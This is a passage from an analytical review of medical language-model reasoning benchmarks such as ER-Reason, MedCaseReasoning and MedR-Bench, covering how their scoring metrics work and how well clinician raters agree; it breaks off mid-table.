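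Newer evidence suggests that models have trouble updating even when no panel is used to score them. In *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment*, Zeng and Zhang (2026) measured prediction error using intensive-care records. When an earlier judgement changed a model's new estimate, it made the estimate worse more often than better. The models also reacted more strongly to signs that a patient's breathing was getting worse than to matching signs of improvement. This held for moderate and strong evidence even after Zeng and Zhang adjusted for how much room each estimate had left to move.

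They also found that, with the current evidence fixed, raising the earlier risk estimate from 10% to 90% raised the new estimate by 26.2 percentage points. Some influence is proper, since a doctor with good reason to think a patient is at high risk should still consider that reason when the next result arrives. This finding is therefore weaker evidence of a fault than the unequal response to good and bad news.

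### ER-Reason follows one patient through several findings

In a traditional script concordance test, each question is independent of the others. *ER-Reason* (Mehandru, Garg and colleagues, 2025) was designed to test how a model's beliefs change as evidence about one patient builds up. It uses 25,174 anonymised notes on 3,437 patients who visited the emergency department of a large academic hospital between 2022 and 2024.

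The current version, from 2026, has 194 cases of this kind. For each, an emergency physician wrote a short summary and a list of three to five possible diagnoses taken from the patient's note. The model then receives one finding at a time, such as a scan or a blood result, paired with one diagnosis on the list. It scores the finding's effect on that diagnosis from −2 to +2 and ranks the whole list again, with its previous ranking in view. At the last step it also names a final diagnosis. There are 787 questions in total, about four per case.

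Two attending emergency physicians scored each question independently and gave exactly the same score 52.6% of the time. A third settled their disagreements. The paper's count of 2,555 physician annotations equals three per question plus one final ranking per case.

Guidelines for traditional script concordance tests recommend 10 to 20 panel members, but Mehandru and colleagues used three physicians because the work needed specialists and took a long time. They also replaced partial credit with the third physician's decision. If one physician says +2 and the other 0, the key contains a single number, and the scores don't show that the experts disagreed. ER-Reason therefore preserves uncertainty about the diagnosis, in the size of each update, but loses most of the information about disagreement among the experts.

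Fournier and colleagues also advise against cases that develop from question to question, since the answers then depend on each other. Mehandru and colleagues deliberately used such cases because emergency physicians work this way. That seems a reasonable trade-off for a benchmark, but the 787 questions provide less information than 787 independent questions would, and one hard case can spoil four or five of them.

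### What a one-step miss and a reversal cost

Plain Cohen's kappa would count a +1 in place of a +2 as a complete disagreement, no better than a −2. ER-Reason uses a weighted version in which larger misses cost more:

weighted kappa = 1 − (sum of weight × observed count) / (sum of weight × expected count)

The sums run over every possible pairing of the physicians' score with the model's score, and the expected counts are those that chance would produce. The weight of a pair is the distance between the two scores divided by 4, the length of the scale. A one-step miss, such as +1 for +2, has a weight of 0.25, and a complete reversal, such as +2 for −2, has a weight of 1.

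Four questions about the invented patient with a pulmonary embolism show how this works:

| New finding | Diagnosis | Physicians | Model | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swollen calf | Pulmonary embolism | +2 | +2 | 0 |
| Clear chest X-ray | Pneumonia | −1 | −2 | 0.25 |
| Normal troponin | Heart attack | −2 | −2 | 0 |
| Pain on breathing in | Heart attack | −1 | +1 | 0.50 |

The observed weights average 0.75 / 4, or 0.19. Pairing each of the physicians' four scores with each of the model's four scores gives the average expected by chance, 0.47. Weighted kappa is therefore 1 − 0.19 / 0.47, or 0.60. (ER-Reason calculates kappa separately for the first finding, the second and so on, and then averages the results.)

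The last row is the most serious error in the table, because the model took evidence against a heart attack as evidence for one. Its penalty is 0.50, the same as for answering 0 where the physicians answered +2. The weights depend only on the distance between answers, so a model that reverses the direction of a weak finding scores no worse than one that misses the importance of a strong finding. Under quadratic weights, a common alternative, the penalty would be 0.06 for a one-step miss and still 1 for a full reversal. Mehandru and colleagues chose linear weights to keep each penalty proportional to the size of the miss.

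A second measure uses Spearman's rank correlation to compare the model's ranking of the diagnoses with the physicians' at each step. The effect of a small disagreement depends on the length of the list. Swapping two neighbouring diagnoses lowers the correlation from 1 to 0.9 in a list of five, but to 0.5 in a list of three.

### Reasoning models had no advantage

Mehandru and colleagues tested eight models under three conditions. In the zero-shot condition, the model received only the case. In the second, it also received the physician's written rationale for the current step, and in the third, it received the case with the physician's rationales for all steps so far.

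| Model | Kappa, zero-shot | Kappa, current rationale | Kappa, all rationales | Final diagnosis, zero-shot | Final diagnosis, all rationales |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 0.691 | 0.809 | 0.807 | 65.5% | 77.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.677 | 0.795 | 0.789 | 69.6% | 85.1% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 0.676 | 0.796 | 0.785 | 70.1% | 88.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.672 | 0.795 | 0.783 | 62.4% | 81.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.662 | 0.771 | 0.758 | 63.4% | 85.1% |
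| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.657 | 0.762 | 0.747 | 68.0% | 79.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 Thinking | 0.652 | 0.756 | 0.742 | 64.2% | 83.5% |
| Phi-4 | 0.538 | 0.719 | 0.691 | 49.5% | 77.3% |

Zero-shot kappas ranged from 0.54 to 0.69. Apart from Phi-4, a small open model from Microsoft, the models scored within 0.04 of each other, with overlapping confidence intervals, so the order of the top seven means little. The paper reports no weighted kappa between the two physicians for comparison.

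The fairest test of extra reasoning is to compare the same model with and without its thinking mode. GPT-5.2 did about equally well either way. Claude Sonnet 4.5 ranked the diagnoses slightly worse with thinking, and its rank correlation was 0.044 lower, a statistically significant difference. Mehandru and colleagues did not vary how long the models could think, so a larger allowance might have changed these results.

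By the paper's count, Claude gave 737 non-zero updates with thinking and 418 without, yet the two kappas were nearly the same, at 0.652 and 0.662. A single agreement score can evidently hide a large difference in how readily a model treats a finding as relevant, which was the habit that worried McCoy and colleagues.

### Do the rationales teach or give away the answer?

Every model's kappa rose by roughly 0.10 to 0.18 when it was given the physician's rationale for the current step. Final diagnoses also improved, with GPT-5.2 Thinking going from 70.1% to 88.1% correct when it had all the rationales. The rationales contain no new facts about the patient, so Mehandru and colleagues suggest that the models' weakness may lie in how they organise and update their beliefs as well as in their knowledge.

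They also caution that a rationale may help partly by directing the model's attention to the diagnosis that matters most, without improving its reasoning. One of their own examples goes further, stating that a tender abdomen is not a typical sign of a clot in the lung, "making it the least likely diagnosis". This gives the model both the direction of the update and the diagnosis's place in the ranking. If many rationales are like it, the gains mainly show that models can use a strong hint. A control condition with the conclusions deleted, or with a note that only names the important finding, would have helped test this.

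The pattern across conditions fits fairly well with the rationales acting as hints. When the models received the earlier rationales in addition to the current one, all eight kappas fell slightly, while all eight rank correlations rose. Hints about earlier steps still help with a ranking because it depends on everything so far, whereas judging one finding needs only the rationale for that finding.

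Another of the paper's experiments counts against the explanation that models struggle with evidence in sequence. Mehandru and colleagues gave the models all the evidence at once and asked only for the diagnosis. This should have been easier if sequence were the main problem, but seven of the eight models did worse, with GPT-5.2 Thinking falling from 70.1% to 61.9%. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of sequence, because the two prompts differed in other ways (the all-at-once version allowed no written explanation). Still, the results give no sign that taking the findings one by one was what limited the models' performance.

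### Numbers in place of written reasons

Scoring updates avoids one of the hardest problems with reference reasoning, because nobody has to decide whether two sentences mean the same thing. In the embolism example, a grader had to judge whether "low oxygen with a clear X-ray fits a blocked artery" was close enough to a reference step about pneumonia. Here the physicians' −1 and the model's −2 differ by one, which a program can calculate without any such judgment. The numbers also capture degrees of belief, whereas a checklist containing "the clear X-ray makes pneumonia unlikely" offers no simple way to give less credit to a model that treats pneumonia as excluded.

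This score does not assess the reasons for a change in belief. A model could lower the likelihood of pneumonia for a bad reason, or because it remembers a similar case, and still match the physicians exactly. ER-Reason asks the model for a one-sentence rationale with every update but does not score it. The physicians wrote rationales for the same questions, and these could serve as reference steps.

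In their 2013 guide, Lubarsky and colleagues call it in a sense misleading to say that the test evaluates clinical reasoning, because it supplies both the hypothesis and the new finding, and the test-taker judges only how the two fit together. It doesn't assess whether someone can think of the right diagnosis or decide what to look for next. Jiang and colleagues likewise regard it as a useful separate test of belief updating, but not a substitute for judging how a model handles uncertainty in free text.

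ER-Reason's prompt explicitly forbids the model from adding a diagnosis to the list. If the list for the woman with the embolism left out a tear in the aorta, another dangerous cause of sudden chest pain, a model that considered it could not include it in its answer. GPT-5.2 Thinking chose the right diagnosis from the list in 70.1% of the 194 cases. On a separate task over the wider set of emergency visits, it had to produce a diagnosis itself and named one in the right category 45.1% of the time. The cases and the marking differ, so the list does not explain the whole gap, but it removes a part of the work that the Rao study found models to be worst at.

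## How is a model's text matched to the reference?

A program can compare ER-Reason's numbers by subtraction, but when the reference is a list of written steps, a grader has to decide whether the model's text contains each step, which is usually worded differently. Benchmark builders used to count shared words and now mostly leave the decision to another language model. A formula then turns the decisions into a score and determines which faults lower it.

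### Why shared words are a poor measure

Gao, Dligach and colleagues (2022), in *DR.BENCH*, assembled six tests related to diagnostic reasoning. In one, a model reads a hospital patient's daily progress note and lists the patient's current problems and diagnoses. The researchers scored the list with ROUGE-L, which finds the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed:

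ROUGE-L recall = words in the shared sequence / words in the reference

ROUGE-L precision = words in the shared sequence / words in the model's text

An F1 score can combine the two. Here is how it would treat two sentences matched to the reference step "The clear X-ray makes pneumonia unlikely" from the invented embolism case:

| Model's sentence | Shared words in order | F1 | Same meaning? |
|---|---|---|---|
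| The clear X-ray makes pneumonia likely | 5 of 6 | 0.83 | No, the opposite |
| Normal lungs on imaging argue against a chest infection | 0 | 0 | Roughly |

Matching reports by their shared words can miss both synonyms and negation. *RadSight* (2026), a paper on radiology images, gives the example of "heart enlargement" and "cardiomegaly", which mean the same but share no words, and of "no evidence of", which reverses a finding. Measures that compare short runs of words don't reliably catch the reversal because, as *Clinically Accurate Chest X-Ray Report Generation* (2019) points out, they look at no more than four words at a time, and the negation can be far from the disease. For example, in "no evidence of consolidation, effusion or pneumothorax", no run of four words contains both "no" and "pneumothorax".

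One remedy is to compare medical concepts. *Medically Aware GPT-3 as a Data Generator for Medical Dialogue Summarization* (2021) kept ROUGE but added a count of the concepts that a summary shared with its reference, and a separate check that the summary negated the right ones. This is a clear improvement for summaries, but a reasoning step links a finding to a diagnosis, and a list of concepts does not record that link. For example, "The normal troponin counts against a heart attack" and "The normal troponin points to a heart attack" contain the same concepts, none of them negated.

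BERTScore, a newer measure, compares numerical representations of the words' meanings. Zhou and colleagues applied it to explanations from twelve models. The average scores all fell between 0.55 and 0.63, and Med42-70B, which the medical experts ranked last, had the highest. The researchers attribute the narrow range to the models repeating details from the question, which makes a weak explanation resemble a good one.

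DR.BENCH used ROUGE-L for only one of its six tasks, and a list of diagnoses contains fewer negations than an argument does. The measure was a more reasonable choice there than it would be for reasoning steps. Even so, according to *A roadmap for medical large language models*, much of the current literature still relies on text comparisons of this kind, along with exam-style questions.

### Reasoning recall and the Wilson disease case

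For MedCaseReasoning, Wu and colleagues used o4-mini to match the model's reasoning to the reference reasons. It considers the arguments for and against each possible match and copies word for word any statement that gives an equivalent justification. According to its instructions, "The patient has a fever due to a viral infection" matches the reference reason "The patient has a fever". The longer sentence adds a cause that the reference lacks, so a statement can match even if part of it is wrong.

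The score is then simple to calculate:

recall for one case = reference reasons found in the model's reasoning / all reference reasons

reasoning recall = the average of these values over all cases

Every case has equal weight, however many reasons it has. If a model finds the only reason in one case and one of three in another, its reasoning recall is (100% + 33%) / 2, or 67%, although it found only two of the four reasons. A sample of 33 cases had 89 reasons, an average of 2.7 per case, so a single decision by the grader typically changes a case's recall by a third or more.

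In the Wilson disease case described earlier, where the reference diagnosis is schizophrenia, Wu and colleagues compared Llama 3.1 8B with a version they had fine-tuned on reasoning from other case reports.

| Reference reason | Original model | Fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Wilson disease has not returned, because there is no abnormal copper build-up or metabolism | Found | Found |
| Tacrolimus is not the cause, because its level had not risen before the psychosis, which continued after the level fell | Not found | Found |
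| There is no sign of drug use or another medical cause | Not found | Found |
| **Recall** | **1/3, or 33%** | **3/3, or 100%** |
| **Diagnosis** | **Post-liver-transplant psychosis** | **Schizophrenia** |

The fine-tuned model's score of 100% is generous, because the published excerpt of its answer includes only half of the reason for dismissing tacrolimus. The excerpt includes the low tacrolimus level but omits that the psychosis continued after the level fell.

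It also uses the patient's low tacrolimus level to rule out the possibility that the body is rejecting the liver because of missed doses of tacrolimus and another drug. This is backwards, since missed doses would cause a low level. The mistake doesn't lower recall because no reference reason concerns rejection.

The improvement in this case is also much larger than average. Across the test set, fine-tuning raised this model's reasoning recall only from 45.1% to 48.5%, while its accuracy on a single attempt rose from 16.1% to 27.8%. (For the three models they fine-tuned, Wu and colleagues' abstract gives average relative gains of 29% in accuracy and 41% in recall. Their results table implies the reverse.)

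### MedR-Bench also counts errors and padding

Qiu and colleagues designed three scores for MedR-Bench that together cover more of these faults. GPT-4o divides the model's reasoning into steps and gives each step one of four labels:

- **Citation:** it only restates information from the case.
- **Repetition:** it restates a conclusion that the model has already reached.
- **Redundancy:** it is irrelevant to the decision.
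- **Reasoning:** it adds something that helps to reach the answer.

Only steps labelled "reasoning" go on to a fact check. For each one, GPT-4o writes search terms, runs them through a search engine such as Google or Bing, summarises the top three pages and decides whether the step agrees with them. It also divides the reference into steps and looks for each of them in the model's text. The scores are:

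efficiency = reasoning steps / all steps in the model's text

factuality = correct reasoning steps / reasoning steps

completeness = reference steps found in the model's text / all reference steps

Suppose a model answers the Wilson disease case with the following invented response, which contains all three reference reasons and two false ones.

| Step | Label | Correct? | In the reference? |
|---|---|---|---|
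| The patient has Wilson disease and a transplanted liver | Citation | | |
| Normal copper metabolism makes a return of Wilson disease unlikely | Reasoning | Yes | Yes |
| The tacrolimus level had not risen before the psychosis, which continued after it fell, so the drug is an unlikely cause | Reasoning | Yes | Yes |
| Nothing suggests drug use or another medical cause | Reasoning | Yes | Yes |
| Tacrolimus cannot affect the brain | Reasoning | No | No |
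| A normal brain scan proves schizophrenia | Reasoning | No | No |
| Wilson disease has therefore not returned | Repetition | | |
| Surgeons first transplanted a liver in the 1960s | Redundancy | | |

Completeness is 3/3 (100%), and MedCaseReasoning's recall would be the same. Efficiency is 5/8 (63%), and factuality is 3/5 (60%). A benchmark that reported only recall would score this response the same as one that gave only the three good reasons. The difference matters because tacrolimus can cause psychosis, and a doctor who believed otherwise might not check the next patient's tacrolimus level.

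Precision would also be 60% here, even if the two extra reasons were sound. Wu and colleagues report only recall because a case report may not list every valid reason.

A web search can show that tacrolimus sometimes causes psychosis, but it can't show that this patient's tacrolimus level had not risen. In Qiu and colleagues' formula, the verdict on a step depends on the step and the search summary, with no separate comparison with the case. A model that misread the patient's results but drew a medically plausible conclusion might therefore pass. The search also covers the open web, whereas Med Evidence Bench excludes unvetted web content.

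### MedThink-Bench compares each expert step with the whole response

Zhou and colleagues' rule for MedThink-Bench doesn't require anyone to divide the model's text. The grader, GPT-4o-mini, receives the question, the model's whole explanation and the experts' steps, and decides for each step separately whether the explanation adequately supports it:

score = expert steps supported by the whole explanation / all expert steps

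The order and length of the model's steps therefore do not affect the score. In the earlier question about a man who develops pneumonia a week after admission, a model might write, "Fever, pus and a new shadow on the X-ray after a week in hospital mean that he has caught a bacterial pneumonia there." This sentence supports the first two expert steps, on bacterial infection and hospital-acquired pneumonia. A rule that paired each expert step with a different sentence would credit it only once. A model that named the bacterium first and spread the same argument over five sentences would earn the same credit as the first model.

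This makes the score less sensitive to style than MedR-Bench's efficiency and factuality scores. In the Wilson example, if GPT-4o split the false sentence about the brain scan into two false steps, factuality would fall from 60% to 50% even though the response was the same. How the experts divided their reasoning still affects the score, as in all three benchmarks.

The formula, however, ignores how the argument develops. A model may raise a possibility, support it and later reject it, and Zhou and colleagues found a case in which the grader credited such an abandoned idea. The formula also doesn't penalize false additions. It measures correctness only at the points the experts listed, although the researchers describe the method as assessing both correctness and comprehensiveness. The invented Wilson response would again score 100%.

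| | MedCaseReasoning | MedR-Bench | MedThink-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the grader looks for | Statements equivalent to each reference reason | Each reference step in the model's text | Support for each expert step in the whole explanation |
| Cost of a false extra step | None | Lower factuality | None |
| Cost of padding | None | Lower efficiency | None |

### Longer answers match more of the reference

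If a score rewards matches and ignores everything else, a model can raise it by writing more. In MedCaseReasoning, the correlation between the length of a model's reasoning and its recall was 0.79. Wu and colleagues' p-value of 0.02 corresponds to a sample of only eight models, which would give a 95% interval of about 0.2 to 0.96. The relationship is probably real, but its strength is very uncertain.

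It is also unclear how much of it is due to length itself, since models that reason at length may be better at diagnosis. MedR-Bench's results for Qwen-QwQ, a wordy open model, suggest that ability isn't the whole explanation. When it had all the test results, its diagnostic reasoning contained 80.0% of the reference steps, the highest completeness among the open models and one of the highest in the study. But its efficiency was only 71.2%, compared with 97.2% for DeepSeek-R1, and its factuality was 84.0%, compared with 98.2% for the best model. Qiu and colleagues conclude that its verbosity helped it include more of the reference.

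The choice of text to score matters for the same reason. DeepSeek-R1 writes out its reasoning, then gives a separate explanation with its answer. MedCaseReasoning scores the reasoning, while MedR-Bench reports scores for both texts and uses the explanation scores in its charts.

Zhao and colleagues tested the effect of length more directly on Med Evidence Bench. They gave DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen3.8-Max the same 284 standard scenarios and 122 laboratory reports under three prompts. One asked for a concise but complete interpretation, one for an interpretation, and one for a detailed interpretation. Scores rose with length in both models and at both levels. Because each model was compared with itself, differences in ability between models can't explain the rise.

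| | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Qwen3.8-Max |
|---|---|---|
| Median length, concise prompt | 506 characters | 824 characters |
| Median length, detailed prompt | 1,905 characters | 2,519 characters |
| Gain per 1,000 characters, standard scenarios (95% interval) | 0.079 (0.056–0.104) | 0.042 (0.024–0.060) |
| Gain per 1,000 characters, laboratory reports (95% interval) | 0.052 (0.033–0.071) | 0.057 (0.033–0.083) |

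The average gain was 0.058 per 1,000 characters, which is substantial for laboratory reports, where no model scored above 0.447. The answers were in Chinese, so 1,000 characters hold much more text than in English. The gain also occurred under a scoring rule that gives zero to any answer with a safety-critical error, so any extra errors in the longer answers did not cancel it out.

Zhao and colleagues then used this average to correct the scores of all ten models:

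adjusted score = score − 0.0000575 × (length − reference length)

The reference length is the median length of all ten models' answers, which is 1,151 characters for standard scenarios and 1,730 for laboratory reports. A laboratory answer that scored 0.60 would drop to about 0.54 if it had 2,730 characters and rise to about 0.66 if it had 730. An adjusted score cannot fall below 0 but has no upper limit, so a short, perfect answer can score more than 1. An answer with a safety-critical error stays at 0.

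The correction did not change the order of the models on the laboratory reports, but it reduced OpenEvidence's lead over Baichuan-M4 from 0.073 to 0.039. On the standard scenarios, Doubao-Seed-2.1-Pro, whose answers averaged 2,181 characters, dropped from 0.453 to 0.407 and fell from second to fourth. Kimi-K3, whose answers were less than half as long, rose from fourth to second.

These adjusted scores, which Zhao and colleagues present as a sensitivity analysis, are useful for testing how fragile a ranking is, but they aren't necessarily fairer than the originals. The formula applies the average of two models' slopes to all ten models, although those two slopes differ by nearly a factor of two. A prompt for more detail also changes what a model writes about as well as how much it writes. If the longer answer names a follow-up test that the patient needs, subtracting points for its length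 penalises it for being more complete.

The experiment also shows why a correlation between models can mislead. The two models in the experiment scored higher when they wrote more. But across all ten models, those with longer answers tended, if anything, to score lower on the laboratory reports (rank correlation of about −0.3), so a benchmark builder who looked only at the leaderboard could have concluded that length didn't matter.

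### Mentioning an item and getting it right

A longer answer is more likely to mention every item in a reference, but it may still be wrong about many of them. *ExpertLongBench* (Ruan, Nair and colleagues, 2025) measures coverage and accuracy separately. It has 11 tasks from nine fields, including writing clinical notes and explaining diagnoses. For each task, experts wrote or refined a checklist of what the text should contain. One language model extracts what the response states on each item, and another compares it with the corresponding part of an expert's text.

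An item counts towards recall if the response contains everything in the expert's version, and towards precision if the expert's version contains everything in the response. F1 combines the two. The researchers define coverage as the share of checklist items that the response addresses, correctly or not.

The overall correlation between coverage and F1 was positive but low. All 11 models covered more than 67% of the items on average, but the best, Gemini 2.0 Flash, had an average F1 of 26.8%. Ruan and colleagues warn that text with high coverage but low F1 can mislead readers because it looks complete. These are older models, and newer ones may well be more accurate.

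The two medical tasks gave very different results:

| | Clinical notes | Diagnosis and reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Checklist items per case | 29 | 11 |
| Coverage, lowest to highest model | 91.0–97.1% | 26.6–66.0% |
| F1, lowest to highest model | 10.9–26.1% | 15.1–46.0% |
| Correlation across the 11 models, from the published scores | 0.26 | 0.92 |

For clinical notes, every model addressed nearly every item, so coverage hardly distinguished between them. For diagnosis, the models that addressed more items were also right more often. Coverage can therefore be informative despite the weak overall correlation. It is least useful when the format of the text, such as the standard headings of a clinical note, prompts a model to write something under every item.

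A strict grading rule also partly explains the low F1 scores. In one example from the grader's instructions, a long list of court dates fails because two are missing. A clinical note that gave four of a patient's five drugs could fail for the same reason, even though it would be far more useful than a note with five wrong drugs.

MedCaseReasoning's grader can also be too lenient if it counts a shared topic as a match. In the Wilson disease case, for example, a model could write that tacrolimus probably caused the psychosis. That statement would address the same topic as the second reference reason but reach the opposite conclusion.

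## How well do clinicians agree with one another?

Comparing a grader with clinicians is the usual way to tell whether it is too lenient or too strict, but clinicians often disagree with one another. In the embolism example, two physicians could disagree about whether the troponin step belongs in the reference, whether the model's answer covers the pneumonia step, or what mark the whole answer deserves.

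Papers tend to call all of these "inter-rater agreement", although high agreement of one kind is no evidence of the others.

### Agreement on what the reference should say

The two emergency physicians in ER-Reason gave a finding exactly the same score only 52.6% of the time. They agreed more on the final diagnosis, where Mehandru and colleagues report a rank correlation of 0.766. That is roughly the correlation between two rankings of four items that differ only in the order of two neighbours.

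Guidelines don't remove this kind of disagreement. In *Performance Comparison of a Neuro-Symbolic Large Language Model System Versus Human Experts*, specialists answered questions about treating an inflamed gallbladder, a condition with published criteria. Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters, was 0.58 among surgeons, 0.52 among gastroenterologists and 0.44 among emergency physicians. Kappa exceeded 0.70 mainly on questions describing a typical case, with features such as fever, unambiguous imaging and low surgical risk.

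Individual clinicians can also differ widely in how close they come to an agreed answer. In *Large language models approach clinician performance in ESC cardiovascular risk stratification*, eight clinicians sorted 30 written cases into three classes of cardiovascular risk. Their kappas against an adjudicated answer key ranged from 0.15 to 0.93. When a benchmark has only one author per reference, each reference could therefore be almost as good as an adjudicated key or nearly useless, depending on who wrote it.

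### Agreement on whether a response contains a step

HealthBench's results suggest that physicians often disagree about whether a response meets a criterion, even when they have the same text in front of them. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026) describes 60,896 met-or-not-met judgements by 186 physicians and gives a range of 55% to 75% for agreement between physicians, compared with the 50% expected if both answered by coin toss.

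Three physicians who marked answers for Med Evidence Bench did much better. They had not helped to write the criteria, and they made 1,296 judgements on the answers of one model to 159 laboratory reports. Zhao and colleagues compared each physician with a reference derived from the other two, and the average kappa was 0.81. The results varied by stage of reasoning:

| Stage | Physicians' mean macro-F1 | Range of kappa |
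|---|---|---|
| Calculation | 0.962 | |
| Safety-critical errors | 0.930 | |
| Identifying information | 0.873 | |
| Evidence matching | 0.871 | 0.64–0.81 |
| Recommendation | 0.809 | |
| Evidence application | 0.801 | 0.48–0.69 |

Agreement was highest where the physicians had little to interpret. In the earlier liver example, it is easy to check whether a response gives the FIB-4 index as 2.9, but harder to judge whether "significant fibrosis cannot be excluded" meets a criterion that requires the response to conclude that the risk is high. The kappas for evidence matching are imprecise because the model met few of those criteria.

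The form of the criteria may explain much of the difference between the two benchmarks. The HealthBench judgements used 34 general criteria that recur across thousands of conversations, while each Med Evidence Bench criterion describes one expected or prohibited behaviour in one case.

### Agreement on overall quality

Jiang and colleagues recount that the IDEA tool for trainees' notes had intraclass correlations of 0.53 for reporting, 0.64 for diagnostic reasoning and 0.63 for decision-making. Revised-IDEA, which describes what earns each point, reached 0.84. The descriptions probably helped, but the comparison overstates their effect because the raters who reached 0.84 belonged to the panel that wrote them and had already discussed their disagreements over 90 notes. When the panel first tried the original tool, on 15 notes, the correlation was 0.55, with a 95% interval from −0.08 to 0.84.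 So we can't tell from these figures how much of the gain new raters would get from the descriptions alone.

Specialists judging language models have often agreed much less. In *Clinical Evaluation of the Clinical Reasoning Process of Large Language Models*, Yano, Kakizaki and colleagues (2026) had four kidney specialists score four models on nine published cases. Each case had nine steps, from summarising the patient's problem to planning for a sudden deterioration, and each step was scored 0 (incorrect), 1 (reasonable but suboptimal) or 2 (correct). The specialists' scores had an intraclass correlation of 0.36.

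Even that figure is for the average of all four specialists. A standard formula converts it to the reliability of one specialist, where R is the reliability of the average and k is the number of raters:

reliability of one rater = R / (k − (k − 1) × R) = 0.36 / (4 − 3 × 0.36) = 0.12

At that level, it would take the averaged scores of nearly 30 specialists to reach 0.8. Agreement was low partly because the models did well. Their mean scores, which appear to be sums of the four specialists' marks, ranged from 6.23 to 7.57 out of 8. When most answers earn nearly full marks, there is little real difference between them for the raters to agree about. Yano and colleagues acknowledge the limited agreement and call their study exploratory.

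In *Blinded two-phase evaluation of large language models in complex cardiac surgery*, five evaluators began with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.08, which is barely better than chance. Kappa rose to 0.13 when they marked the responses again after seeing suggested answers. The paper concludes that the suggested answers helped recalibrate the evaluators' judgement, but the rise of 0.05 is very small.

Agreement can also be high. In *Diagnostic Accuracy of Multimodal Large Language Models for Four-Class Benchmark*, two assessors rated the quality of models' reasoning about blistering diseases of the mouth and reached a weighted kappa of 0.88 before discussing their ratings. The benchmark covers only four classes of disease, so the assessors had fewer acceptable arguments to consider than a heart surgeon does.

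### The same two physicians on easy and hard material

Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2026) report the widest set of agreement figures in *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*. They tested OpenAI's o1 models from 2024, and two physicians marked the responses in each task.

| What the two physicians judged | Responses | Same mark | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Differential diagnosis, published hospital conferences | 143 | 84% | 0.66 |
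| Next diagnostic test, published hospital conferences | 130 | 87% | 0.26 |
| Written reasoning, on Revised-IDEA | 80 | 99% | 0.89 |
| Treatment decisions | 15 | | 0.71 |
| Older diagnostic cases, total score | 6 | | 0.42 |
| Differential diagnosis, emergency patients | 911 | 54% | 0.51 |

Some of these kappas need careful interpretation. The 0.26 is an example of the kappa paradox, in which kappa is low despite high agreement because most ratings fall in one category. Here, the model chose the correct test in 87.5% of cases. The high kappa of 0.89 depends on at most three of the 80 responses, because 78 earned a perfect score and the physicians disagreed on only one. The 0.42 comes from six responses.

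The two differential diagnosis tasks are the most informative pair to compare. According to the preprint *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, the same two physicians marked both on the same scale, from 0 (nothing on the list comes close to the diagnosis) to 5 (the list contains the exact diagnosis). They gave the same mark 84% of the time for the conference cases and 54% for the emergency patients.

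They had even settled the correct diagnoses for the emergency patients themselves beforehand, by reading each full record separately and then discussing their differences. Agreement on the reference therefore did not ensure agreement on how well a list matched it. (The conference lists were also easier to mark alike, because most of them contained the exact diagnosis.)

Mehandru and colleagues cite the 54% to defend their own 52.6%, arguing that their physicians had the harder task. The figures are similar, but one measures agreement on how a new finding should change a doctor's mind, and the other measures agreement on how good a finished list is.

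The kappa of 0.51 also indicates better agreement than the 54% agreement rate suggests. An unweighted kappa of 0.51 would require chance agreement of only 7%, which is implausible when so many lists scored 4 or 5. Brodeur and colleagues presumably used a weighted kappa, as they did for the other tasks, and many of the disagreements were probably by a single point.

### What a written rubric changes

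In the clearest before-and-after test, Xie, Fang and Hu (2026, *LLMs build inconsistent knowledge graphs from one immune-checkpoint corpus*) used language models to extract short statements from abstracts about drugs that help the immune system attack tumours. Each statement links two things by a relation, such as "nivolumab treats melanoma". Two experts then judged separately whether each statement was correct.

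The two clinicians agreed on only 55% of the first 51 statements they marked, because one was systematically stricter than the other. Both then marked the same statements again using a written rubric, which asked only whether the cited sentence supported the statement. Later they marked 100 new statements.

| Round | Same mark | Kappa | Both rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51 statements, no rubric | 55% | 0.05 | |
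| The same 51, with the rubric | 92% | 0.29 | 1 |
| 100 new statements, with the rubric | 94% | 0.54 | 4 |

The third row matters most because the experts had never seen those statements, so familiarity can't explain their 94% agreement. Familiarity could have raised agreement on the original 51 statements.

Kappa rose far less than agreement in the second round because nearly every statement was correct. In the third round, agreement rose by only two points, but kappa almost doubled because there were a few more statements that both experts rejected. Xie and colleagues therefore also report a version of kappa that sets chance agreement at 50%, which gives 0.84 and 0.88 for the two rounds. This version removes the effect of having so few incorrect statements, but it can't be used to tell whether the experts would agree about errors, because there were only five statements across the two rounds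 that both rejected.

The rubric specified which question the experts should answer, without adding to their knowledge, and as a result at least 19 of the first 51 statements received a different mark from one expert. A stricter rubric might have produced equally good agreement and a much lower score for the models. High agreement under a rubric is evidence that people can apply it consistently, but it doesn't show that the rubric sets the right standard.

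### What adjudication settles and what it hides

A benchmark needs one answer per item, so someone has to settle disagreements. Brodeur and colleagues used discussion for some tasks and a third physician for others, and ER-Reason also used a third physician. For the four disagreements that remained in the second round, Xie and colleagues went through their rubric clause by clause so that seniority would not decide them.

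Adjudication can correct plain mistakes, such as an overlooked test result, but the final marks don't show how often physicians disagreed. If the 52.6% agreement rate applies to all 787 of ER-Reason's questions, the third physician settled about 370 of them. In Brodeur and colleagues' study, physicians gave different marks to 415 of the 911 emergency lists and resolved the differences by discussion. It is unclear whether they chose the better-argued mark or deferred to the more confident speaker.

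Adjudication can also make physicians look more accurate than they would be at the bedside, where they usually have no adjudicator. *Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models* compared AI models with physicians on 90 questions. The physicians' accuracy was 73.3% on questions answered by one physician and 91.7% on questions answered by two, with an adjudicator settling their differences. The two groups of questions were different and fairly small, so chance may explain some of the gap.

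Xie and colleagues show a simple way to test how much adjudication matters. For the first 51 statements, they found that deciding every disagreement the other way left the overall score unchanged. For the next 100, they did not adjudicate but calculated the score twice, once counting a statement as correct only if both experts accepted it and once if either did. Over all 151 statements, the two scores were 91.4% and 95.4%, so adjudication could not have moved the result by more than four points.

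### Why a model can seem to agree better than physicians do

Papers often set a model's agreement with a consensus beside the agreement between two physicians. The comparison usually favours the model, because a consensus contains fewer individual mistakes than one physician's answers. Suppose that the model and every physician each give the correct yes-or-no mark 80% of the time, with independent errors:

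| Comparison | Expected agreement |
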